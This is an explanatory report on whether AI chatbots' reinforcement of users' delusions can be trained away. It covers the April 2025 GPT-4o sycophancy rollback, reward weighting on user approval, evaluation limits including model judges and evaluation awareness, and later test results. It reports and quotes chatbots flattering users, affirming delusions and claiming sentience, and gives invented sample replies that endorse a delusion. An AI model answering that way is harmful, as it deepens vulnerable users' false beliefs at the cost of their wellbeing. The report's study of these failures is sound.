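# Whether fixes made since 2025 show that delusion reinforcement in chatbots can be trained away

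## What would it mean to train delusion reinforcement away?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Like its rivals, it runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict which words come next and writes its replies by doing so repeatedly. People use chatbots for help with homework and computer code, and also talk to them about their private lives. Some of these people have delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite evidence against them.

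In the summer of 2025, news articles described users whose delusions had deepened over long conversations with a chatbot that went along with the delusions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) connects such reports with hospital stays and a few suicides. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is still unclear how often the chatbot causes the crisis and how often it merely accompanies one.

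OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Since then, it and other companies have retrained models, added safeguards around them and reported large drops in bad replies. These drops don't by themselves show that training has removed the behavior from the model, because bad replies can become rarer for other reasons. A company might teach its model to handle only the dozen delusions that its testers thought of, or leave the model unchanged and catch the worst conversations before it answers. Users may well be better off either way, but the model may still reinforce a delusion that nobody planned for.

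### What counts as reinforcement

Delusion reinforcement means a chatbot treating a user's delusional belief as true, adding to it, or helping the user act on it. In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that whenever he thinks about his sister, his upstairs neighbor knocks on the pipes, so the neighbor must be reading his mind. He also says he has not slept for three nights. The chatbot might answer, "The timing is too exact to be chance. He may be testing how far into your thoughts he can reach. Write down every knock and what you were thinking, and don't mention it to your sister yet." That reply treats the mind-reading as real, adds a motive the man had not mentioned, and tells him to record the knocks and keep this from his sister.

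It might instead take the man's fear seriously without supporting his belief: "That sounds frightening, and three nights without sleep would wear anyone down. I don't believe your neighbor can read your thoughts, and pipes often knock when the heating comes on. Could you call your sister or a doctor today?"

In its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for the second kind of reply, which affirms the user's feelings without affirming or escalating an ungrounded belief. The document's examples show that the right reply also depends on the user's distress. When a user remarks that television newscasters can read his thoughts, OpenAI approves of a gentle reply that raises the possibility of coincidence and asks about times when the newscasters' words did not match his thoughts. When he adds that this is stressing him and asks why they are targeting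 him, OpenAI faults the same reply for missing his distress.

Researchers turn the definition into scoring rules in different ways. Nicholls and colleagues score each reply from 0 to 3 on separate scales for accepting the delusional premise, adding new delusional content, and advising the user to act on the belief. Kirgis and colleagues use a single label for treating a delusional premise as true or introducing problematic ideas or pseudoscience, and they count harmful advice separately. The chatbot's instruction to log every knock would probably count toward a different measure in each study. Rates from two tests are therefore hard to compare, even when both are called delusion reinforcement.

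### Why flattery is a separate fault

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user through praise or agreement at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that public discussion has largely blamed sycophancy for delusions that grow in conversation with chatbots. Sycophancy and delusion reinforcement do overlap, as when a model agrees with a man's delusion about his neighbor because agreement pleases him.

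Flattery and endorsement can also occur separately. "You're an unusually observant person, and it took courage to write this, but your neighbor can't read your mind" flatters the user without endorsing the delusion. One of the bad replies in OpenAI's Model Spec endorses a delusion without complimenting the user. It says the newscaster idea makes perfect sense and asks whether it happens more on certain channels. A chatbot can reinforce a delusion just by responding to it with curiosity. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has gone two nights without sleep and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The company conceded that ChatGPT might take this for play and subtly reinforce the idea by exploring it.

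Sycophancy may itself be more than one behavior. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguish sycophantic agreement, where a model repeats a user's false claim despite answering correctly when asked neutrally, from sycophantic praise, where it gives exaggerated compliments whether or not the claim is correct. They warn that reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other. Their definition of agreement suits arithmetic, which has an answer key, better than delusions, because a man's feeling that he was chosen for a mission is harder to check.

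The meaning of "sycophancy" also varies. Both Kirgis and colleagues and Nicholls and colleagues use it for praise alone, whereas OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also includes validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. So when a developer reports less sycophancy, readers have to check whether the test covered delusions.

### Where a fix can act

The deepest place to intervene is post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text and shapes how it behaves as an assistant. OpenAI describes two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from ideal responses written by humans or other models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward signal. There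 are usually several reward signals with different weights, covering whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

A developer can add better examples, add a reward signal or change the weights. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company had clinicians write ideal responses to prompts related to mental health. Changes made in post-training become part of the model, so they are present wherever the model is used.

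A system prompt is a much shallower fix. It consists of standing instructions, placed before the conversation, that the model reads along with the user's messages. These instructions change the model's behavior without retraining it, so removing them leaves the underlying model as it was. Developers can edit a system prompt quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI did so late on a Sunday night, before it began the full rollback. Developers also use system prompts for routine changes of manner. OpenAI's *Model release notes* list a "Personality System Prompt Update" of January 22, 2026, meant to make the GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational.

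Routing changes which model answers a message. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they reply. The switch is temporary and happens message by message, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that Willison (2025) reproduced, so a user may get a single answer from another model and then return to the one they chose. Routing is hard to classify as either training or a safeguard, because it helps only if the second model behaves better, and that better behavior presumably comes from the model's own post-training.

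The other fixes are part of the product around the model. OpenAI lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that block replies the model has already written if they go against its safety training, along with reminders to take a break during very long sessions. The company has also introduced safety summaries, which give the model relevant earlier context when risk emerges gradually, within one conversation or across several.

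### What a test can see

Finding out which of these changes was responsible for an improvement requires testing the chatbot, and testers first need to know which model they are using. A snapshot is one dated version of a model, and several snapshots can share a name such as GPT-4o. A rollback is a return to an earlier snapshot. OpenAI's *chatgpt-4o-latest* page tells programmers that snapshots let them lock in a version so that its behavior stays consistent. Other names are reassigned to new versions over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on November 24, 2026 the company updated the version behind "chat-latest", the name for the newest model in ChatGPT, and that it will continue to do so regularly. Two teams that test a model under the same name a month apart can therefore be testing different versions.

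Most researchers test models through the API, the interface for programmers, because they can automate it and run thousands of conversations cheaply. Ordinary users use the app or website, where the company's system prompt, filters, memory and routing may all affect the responses. The API is usually the closest outsiders can get to the bare model, but Kirgis and colleagues caution that researchers may not know the underlying configuration there either.

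The length of a conversation also matters, because a model reads the earlier messages before each reply and adapts to them. Nicholls and colleagues explain that this lets a model pick up a user's tone and way of seeing things, which is useful until the conversation turns delusional. The model also adapts to its own earlier replies. *The Dynamics of Delusion* describes how a model's tendency to stay consistent with those replies can carry an early error into later ones. The man with the noisy pipes could then get a more confident answer on the fifth night because of what the chatbot told him on the first.

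To study this under equal conditions, some researchers replay conversations, asking a model to continue one whose earlier replies another model wrote. In *DelusionEval* (2026), Moore, Mock and colleagues give each model a real transcript up to a certain user message, collect one reply, and then return to the original transcript for the next test. Every model therefore gets the same material, but the test can't show whether a model would have steered the conversation elsewhere early on.

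The replies also need grading, and the grader is often a model judge, a language model that grades another model's replies against written criteria. This makes large tests affordable, but Nicholls and colleagues cite research in which such judges rated replies too generously and missed failures that human experts caught. The model under test may also show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes that it is probably being tested, which may change how it behaves. A stream of textbook delusions from a user with no history could make a test easy to recognize.

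### Three readings of a lower rate

A new version of a chatbot could reinforce delusions less often than the old one on some test for three reasons. Training may have weakened the tendency itself, so that it stays weak in new situations (general change). Training may instead have stopped the behavior only in situations like those trained on (narrow suppression). Or the model's tendency may remain while routing, filters or prompts limit the harm (outside containment). These explanations predict different behavior in situations the original test did not cover.

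| Where to look | General change | Narrow suppression | Outside containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar delusional themes | Rate stays low | Rate climbs back toward the old level | Low only if the safeguard recognizes the theme |
| Very long conversations | Rate stays low | Rate climbs as the talk drifts from the training examples | Low only while the safeguard keeps triggering |
| Related behaviors nobody targeted, such as flattery or claims to be conscious | Some improvement | Little or none | None, unless the safeguard happens to cover them |
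| The bare model without safeguards | Rate stays low | Low on familiar patterns, high elsewhere | Old rate returns |
| Later versions | Unrelated updates leave the gain in place | Gain is fragile and may need fresh training | Gain lasts as long as the company keeps the safeguard |

These are tendencies, and the row on related behaviors is the loosest. If praise and agreement are separate inside a model, training could thoroughly remove the habit of endorsing delusions and leave the compliments untouched, so continued flattery would be only weak evidence against a general change. The last row needs care because a later version may come out of an entirely new round of training, in which case nothing in the old model carries over by itself. A developer can reuse the method, so the fair question is whether it still works without a new patch for each new failure.

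Several of these readings can be true of the same product. A model may have improved modestly in general, learned to avoid a few notorious patterns almost completely, and sit behind a router.

A single test score cannot distinguish a general change from narrow suppression or outside containment. In a hypothetical test of 100 conversations, most of them about surveillance and secret messages, the old version of a model reinforces the delusion in 40 and the new version in 10. A general change would produce that drop, but so would narrow suppression if the developer had trained on the same themes. Such an overlap is likely when one company does both the training and the measuring. OpenAI says that its written guides to sensitive conversations help it teach its models and track their performance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* adds that the company built its mental health test around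 cases where its existing models fell short. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it means the test measures progress on faults the company already knew about. Outside containment would also produce the drop if the conversations ran through the chat interface, where a router could send the alarming messages to another model.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) similarly argues that two models can get the same sycophancy score for different reasons, one seeking approval and the other avoiding conflict, and that the same fix may not work on both or carry over equally well to new situations.

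Running the 100 conversations through the API would bypass the router, but it would not distinguish general change from narrow suppression. To do that, a tester has to keep the snapshot fixed and vary the conversation, either by using delusions unlike any public example or by testing the same delusion at the fifth message and again at the five-hundredth. To measure what the safeguards add, the tester has to send the same conversation through different routes. This comparison is slow for outsiders because, as Kirgis and colleagues found, ChatGPT's router can't be tested at scale through the API. Their research assistants copied messages into the chat window by hand, one turn at a time.

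## What went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025, and what did the rollback fix?

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. OpenAI had launched it in May 2024 and had since released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Each update involved new post-training and produced a new snapshot of the model. The April 25 update lasted about four days, and OpenAI's explanations of it give outsiders a rare look at how a training change can accidentally make a chatbot more agreeable.

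### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI said it had made subtle changes to how the model responded, to make it more proactive and better at guiding conversations.

Users soon posted screenshots of more blatant sycophancy. Willison (2025), a software developer, highlighted a Reddit user's joke plan to sell excrement on a stick, which ChatGPT called genius. Other replies endorsed what looked like delusions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user reported that after an hour of conversation the model insisted that the user was a divine messenger.

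People shared these replies because they were striking, so we can't tell from them how often the model behaved this way. Some users were also testing it. VentureBeat (2025) describes a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions, and GPT-4o praised that user's clarity and self-trust. The pretense hardly excuses the reply, since a sincere user could have typed the same words.

On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made its personality too sycophantic (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). That night the company changed the system prompt. Willison published the old and new wording, which another user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe." The new one told it to be warm,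 honest and direct, and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

OpenAI confirmed that the old system prompt's line about the user's vibe did not cause the problem, although an employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had at first attributed it to a system message with unintended effects. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer than the problem had existed. OpenAI used a new prompt as a temporary workaround while it replaced the underlying model. It said the new prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, but gave no figures.

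OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday, April 28, and it took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, the company published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it attributed the fault to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. It published a longer account, with details of training and testing, on May 2.

### How user approval entered the reward

In its May 2 account, OpenAI described a primary reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check." The update added another signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI did not explain how it turned these ratings into a score. Developers commonly train a separate model to predict which replies people will approve of and use its prediction as the score.

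This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also approve of replies that agree with them. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, in which models trained to predict human preferences often favored well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how a second signal can weaken the first without changing it. Suppose a user asks about a hopeless business plan. A frank reply scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted approval, while an admiring reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal carries 70 percent of the weight and approval carries 30 percent, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.62. If each carries half, the admiring reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and training makes admiration more likely even though the primary signal's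 scores haven't changed. The admiring reply overtakes the frank one when approval exceeds about 44 percent of the weight, so a moderate change can look harmless until another change also favors approval.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the primary signal's influence, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

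OpenAI called this an early assessment and presented no experiment in which it had retrained the model without the thumbs data. The best support comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The reporters write that teams inside OpenAI examined what went into the update and also concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the thumbs data this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first account had described thumbs feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models, so what was new may have been the use of a separate signal or the weight given to it.

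There is less evidence about the role of memory. ChatGPT can store facts about a user and draw on earlier conversations, and the April 25 update changed when GPT-4o saved such memories. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. If a chatbot's replies on Monday affirmed a user's belief in a cosmic mission, memory can bring that belief into a new conversation on Tuesday, when the user might otherwise have started afresh.

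### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's checks before release included offline evaluations, which tested the model on fixed sets of prompts covering math, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch. These focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might do with the model, but also covered high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. They could miss a man who believes that the radio is sending him messages, because he is not malicious and may never ask a question that sounds dangerous.

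The company also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their responses with those of other users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the standout was a version that employees called HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared. OpenAI had both trained and judged the model partly on user approval, so flattery could raise both scores. The test also averaged over many people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about seven people in a test group of 10,000. The model could seriously harm those seven without visibly changing the average.

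Human testers came closest to catching the problem. Before each launch, OpenAI has employees try the new model in what it informally calls vibe checks. Some reported that this model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too prone to prolonging conversations and validating users with over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. This account is hard to reconcile with the previous one unless the discussion never became part of the formal review. Either way, OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it, and later called that the wrong decision.

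None of the evaluations OpenAI required before release tracked sycophancy. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asks what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. A test for excessive praise in single replies would probably have caught GPT-4o's praise for a plan to sell "shit on a stick". It might well have missed a model that calmly accepts a delusion, or one that starts to do so only after an hour of conversation.

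### What OpenAI promised

In its first account, OpenAI mostly listed planned changes to the product. It said it would refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, add more guardrails for honesty, let more users test models before release, and expand its evaluations. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several default personalities.

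Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, took questions on Reddit just after the rollback. VentureBeat reports that Jang considered system prompts too blunt to make a model disagree gracefully, and said OpenAI was relying more on changes in training. This was an early sign that the company did not see Sunday night's prompt as a lasting fix.

The May 2 promises dealt mainly with how OpenAI decides to release a model:

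- Add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (making things up) as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good.
- Give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version first.
- Measure better how closely models follow the Model Spec.
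- Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

These steps address the failure that had just happened. Neither list mentions delusions, although in the second account OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and said this would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

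One public sign of a quicker response came on June 6, 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. Automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags, though OpenAI did not say what content was flagged. The withdrawal shows that OpenAI would act on an automated alarm, but not whether a delusional conversation would have triggered one.

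### What the rollback restored

A rollback restores an earlier version of a model without retraining it, so that version still has whatever tendencies it had when the company replaced it. How much this rollback fixed therefore depends on how GPT-4o behaved in late March.

OpenAI described the restored version as having more balanced behavior. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, the update from late March, and report that it was one of the sycophantic versions Altman had meant by "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because an earlier version would have lost gains in math, science and coding. The two descriptions are compatible, since GG could be less sycophantic than HH and still too sycophantic.

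OpenAI's two accounts included no sycophancy score for either version, so they don't show how much milder the restored version was. The press could offer only spot checks. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It allowed for a metaphorical sense, then replied that there is no evidence that any human is a literal deity. That is a sound answer to a single blunt question, but it reveals little about how ChatGPT would answer the hundredth message from someone who has been discussing their divinity for a week.

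GG also seems to have stayed in place for some time. OpenAI's release notes list only one more change to GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August 2025, a May 12 edit to its system instructions about generating images. The notes may be incomplete, since OpenAI had just admitted that past notes lacked detail. Going by the public record, though, the retraining OpenAI had promised against sycophancy did not reach GPT-4o in those three months. The model later came back for paying users, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

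The episode is good evidence that post-training can quickly make a model more sycophantic. The behavior became obvious within days of a new snapshot's release, and OpenAI traced it to that snapshot's training. OpenAI also said that one signal had been holding sycophancy "in check", which suggests that the model already tended to agree with users and that part of the reward counteracted this. If so, the older snapshot had the same tendency under better control, and each new round of post-training could strengthen it again.

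### Delusional conversations before and after

Cases of delusion reinforcement do not cluster in the four days when the April 25 snapshot was in use, as they should if that snapshot had been the source. However, few sources identify the snapshot behind a conversation, so dates are often the only way to work out the version.

The earliest evidence concerns emotional attachment. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Posts about attachment to the chatbot and about using it for therapy began to rise around GPT-4o's release on May 13, 2024, and posts about AI being sentient began to rise around the end of July. The researchers allowed their trend lines to bend only on the dates of twelve major model releases, and they make no formal causal claim. Attachment is different from delusion, and many of the posts describe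 help that users valued. But the kind of intimate use in which delusions can develop was becoming more visible almost a year before the April 2025 update.

Reports of apparently delusional conversations also began before the April update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other leaders received an influx of puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Going by OpenAI's release notes, they were probably using the January 29 snapshot, or GG if they wrote in the last days of March.

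Futurism's *Reality Break* describes Jacquez, a man who is suing OpenAI. He says he was already in active psychosis by April 2025, after an earlier hospitalization that he connects with ChatGPT. That month OpenAI upgraded memory so that ChatGPT could draw on all past conversations. Transcripts in the lawsuit show the chatbot declaring within a day that it was a sentient, spiritual being. The upgrade came about two weeks before the April 25 update, so the likely snapshot is again GG. The timing fits OpenAI's remark about memory making matters worse in some cases, but a single case involving a man who was already ill isn't enough to establish that memory was the cause.

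Such conversations continued after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who fell under the chatbot's influence through the spring and summer. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Not all of these crises involved delusions, and the article does not date each one. But GG, the version OpenAI had restored, was the default for nearly all of that spring and summer until August.

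Court filings can be even vaguer about which version of the model was involved. In a complaint published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), lawyers allege that the chatbot "changed dramatically and without warning" early in 2025 and then endlessly affirmed a user's theory about bending time to travel faster than light. The user spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities. This is one side's account, and the change could refer to the January, March or April snapshot.

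*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record, drawn from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Where the logs identify a model, 81 percent of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8 percent with GPT-5. The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2 percent of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 percent. The logs name only the model family, so they can't separate GG from HH.

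The shortest dated log covers 346 days, and the study appeared in March 2026, so every dated log must have started before the April update. The delusions may have started later, after months of ordinary use. But the logs span several snapshots, and the update's four days in April can account for only a small part of them.

The missing snapshot names also affect how to interpret later tests of "GPT-4o." Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that when Altman announced the April 25 update, it was available only in ChatGPT and not yet through the API. OpenAI withdrew it days later. GG had been in the API since March under the name chatgpt-4o-latest. Researchers who later used GPT-4o as the bad example to compare newer models with were therefore probably testing GG or another surviving snapshot. A poor score for one of those snapshots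 is evidence about a model that OpenAI had kept and, in GG's case, had chosen as the fix.

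## How much did retraining change OpenAI's later models?

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. On a test OpenAI built later, GPT-5's August 15 snapshot gave acceptable replies in only 27 percent of difficult conversations about delusions, psychosis and mania. On October 3 the company replaced that snapshot with a retrained one. It published the results on October 27 and estimated that replies falling short of its mental health standards had become 65 to 80 percent less common.

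### What OpenAI changed on October 3

OpenAI started the retraining from written guides, which it calls taxonomies. Each guide lists the features of one kind of sensitive conversation and describes good and bad replies. The mental health guide covers psychosis and mania, along with less severe signs such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI put psychosis and mania first because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. Its work on suicide was already addressing the most acute form of depression.

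More than 170 clinicians from OpenAI's network of nearly 300 took part, including psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. Between them, they wrote ideal responses, analyzed the model's replies, rated the safety of replies from different models and gave general advice. OpenAI says that each clinician did at least one of these things, but it doesn't say how many wrote ideal responses.

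OpenAI then used these guides to post-train the model, but it did not publish the details of its method. It could have used the clinicians' responses for supervised fine-tuning, used a model judge that applied the guides to supply a reward signal, or done both.

OpenAI also revised its Model Spec to state more explicitly what it described as longstanding goals. Under the new wording, the model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental or emotional distress, and should respond safely and with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania. The word "ungrounded" is useful because a model can detect that a belief lacks support without having to diagnose the user or prove the belief false, neither of which it could do reliably from a chat.

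A sample reply shows what OpenAI was aiming for. After many earlier messages, a user writes that a vessel hovered above his house, that planes are targeting him, and that "they" are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The model answers that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It doesn't dispute the sighting, and says that what he saw may still feel unexplained. It then leads him through a breathing and grounding exercise and suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or the 988 crisis line. Because OpenAI chose this example, it illustrates the goal better than the typical result.

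OpenAI made other changes to ChatGPT in the same period, including routing, break reminders and wider access to crisis hotlines, so any measurement on live users could reflect those changes as well as the retraining.

### Three results for psychosis and mania

OpenAI reported separate results for psychosis and mania, for suicide and self-harm, and for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The psychosis and mania category is the closest to delusion reinforcement, although a reply can also fail in that category by mishandling mania without endorsing a delusional belief.

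| Conversations | Result for the October model | Compared with | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging ones in live ChatGPT traffic | 65% fewer replies that did not fully comply with the guides | GPT-5, August 15 | OpenAI's own estimate |
| More than 1,000 hard test conversations | 92% compliant, up from 27% | GPT-5, August 15 | Model judge |
| Challenging ones that clinicians reviewed (n=677) | 39% fewer undesired replies | GPT-4o | Psychiatrists and psychologists |

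The middle row shows the largest improvement. Compliance rose from 27 to 92 percent, so failures fell from 73 to 8 percent. That is a drop of 65 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 89 percent. The 65 percent reduction in live traffic is a relative figure, and it matches the 65-point drop only by coincidence.

Much of the gap between 89 and 65 percent may come from how OpenAI chose the test conversations. It built the test around existing models' known failures, which can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally good models each give a bad reply in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and 40 of those conversations are the same for both. On a test built from the older model's 100 failures, the older model fails all 100 and the newer one fails 40, so the failure rate appears to fall by 60 percent although nothing has improved. OpenAI's test was less skewed than this, since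 the August snapshot passed 27 percent of it. But the company published no figure for a fresh set of equally hard conversations, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the selection.

OpenAI's two documents also define a good reply differently. In its announcement, OpenAI described 92 percent as the share of replies that complied with desired behavior. In the system card addendum, the same scores, 0.926 and 0.273, are the share of replies that contained nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. This is a lower standard, because a stiff reply that doesn't help a frightened person could still meet it.

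The clinicians could take such things into account, and their result is the most modest of the three. But they compared the new model with GPT-4o, and OpenAI's October documents contain no GPT-4o score on the automated test, so the clinicians' 39 percent reduction can't be compared directly with the model judge's 89 percent. OpenAI also left out the underlying rates. A 39 percent reduction could mean a fall from 50 bad replies in 100 to about 30, or from 10 to about 6.

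Disagreement among the clinicians probably made the improvement look smaller than it was. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 71 to 77 percent of replies across the three subject areas. If, for example, 40 percent of GPT-4o's replies and 10 percent of the new model's were truly undesirable, the true reduction would be 75 percent. If each clinician misjudged 15 percent of replies at random, two clinicians would agree about 75 percent of the time, as OpenAI's did. They would mark 43 percent of GPT-4o's replies and 22 percent of the new model's as undesirable, so the measured reduction would be only 49 percent. This calculation assumes that every reply has a correct grade, but some of the disagreement may reflect real differences of clinical opinion about how to talk to someone with a delusion.

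The ratings could also have been biased in the other direction. The clinicians who rated replies came from the same pool as those who wrote the ideal replies, and OpenAI does not say whether the raters knew which model had written each reply.

The live traffic figure matters most to users, but it is also the hardest to measure. OpenAI estimates that one in 10,000 messages shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it has to find these messages before it can grade the replies. It acknowledges that a system sensitive enough to catch most of them will also flag many harmless messages, and that small differences in method can change the numbers considerably. OpenAI credits the 65 percent reduction to the new version of GPT-5. It also reported a 65 percent reduction for suicide and self-harm, which it credits to both the improved model and additional safeguards.

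The rest of the addendum shows that the model improved mostly where OpenAI had aimed. On emotional reliance, the other new target, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7 to 97.6 percent. Most other categories moved by a few points. Acceptable replies on harassment, for instance, rose from 65.3 to 70.6 percent, while those on extremism fell from 93.3 to 92.5. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the October model was slightly less accurate than its predecessor (44 percent against 46) and made things up slightly more often, so the improvement did not come from greater care about facts in general. These results fit narrow suppression, but they also fit a general change confined to conversations with distressed people, because none of these other categories is close enough to delusion to show which occurred.

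OpenAI also claimed more than 95 percent reliability in a new set of long conversations. It reported this figure under suicide and self-harm, and its chart shows requests for instructions on those subjects. It gave no matching figure for delusions.

### Spiral-Bench and the Princeton audit

A team outside OpenAI, mostly at Princeton University, tested the new model using a method that built on an existing test called Spiral-Bench. Sam Paech, an independent researcher who later joined the team, created Spiral-Bench in the summer of 2025. As The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* explains, an openly available model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each with the model being tested. GPT-5 acts as the judge, marking protective and risky behaviors in each reply and rating the strength of each from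 1 to 3. The benchmark converts the totals into a safety score from 0 to 100.

Paech instructed Kimi K2 to let itself be led into delusional thinking but not to start it, which helps the test detect chatbots that introduce strange ideas themselves. A model listed as GPT-5 scored highest, with 87 points. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored lowest, with 22.4, after making suggestions such as smearing a drop of blood on a tuning fork.

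Kirgis and colleagues used 14 of the 30 opening messages in their audit. Five suggested mania or psychosis, five concerned conspiracy theories, and four were open-ended, such as a question about what the brain's magnetic fields might be for. The team ran each opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant, through both the API and the ChatGPT interface, for a total of 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Two research assistants graded every reply for four negative and four positive behaviors, as did GPT-5.

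The scores below are averages of the two human graders' scores. A score of 1 could mean one mild instance in every reply, or one strong instance in every third reply. Graders could mark several instances in one reply, so scores can exceed 3.

| Behavior (average strength per reply) | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
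| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Escalation | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

In ChatGPT, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 on negative behaviors. Delusion reinforcement fell by 70 percent from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and sycophancy fell by 53 percent. Each estimate is rough because it rests on only 14 conversations, but the difference in delusion reinforcement is too large to put down to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for that behavior runs from about 2.2 to 5.0 for GPT-4o and from about 0.6 to 1.6 for GPT-5. The intervals for pushback overlap heavily, so the audit gives little evidence that GPT-5 contradicted users more often. GPT-5 seems to have improved mainly by reinforcing delusions less.

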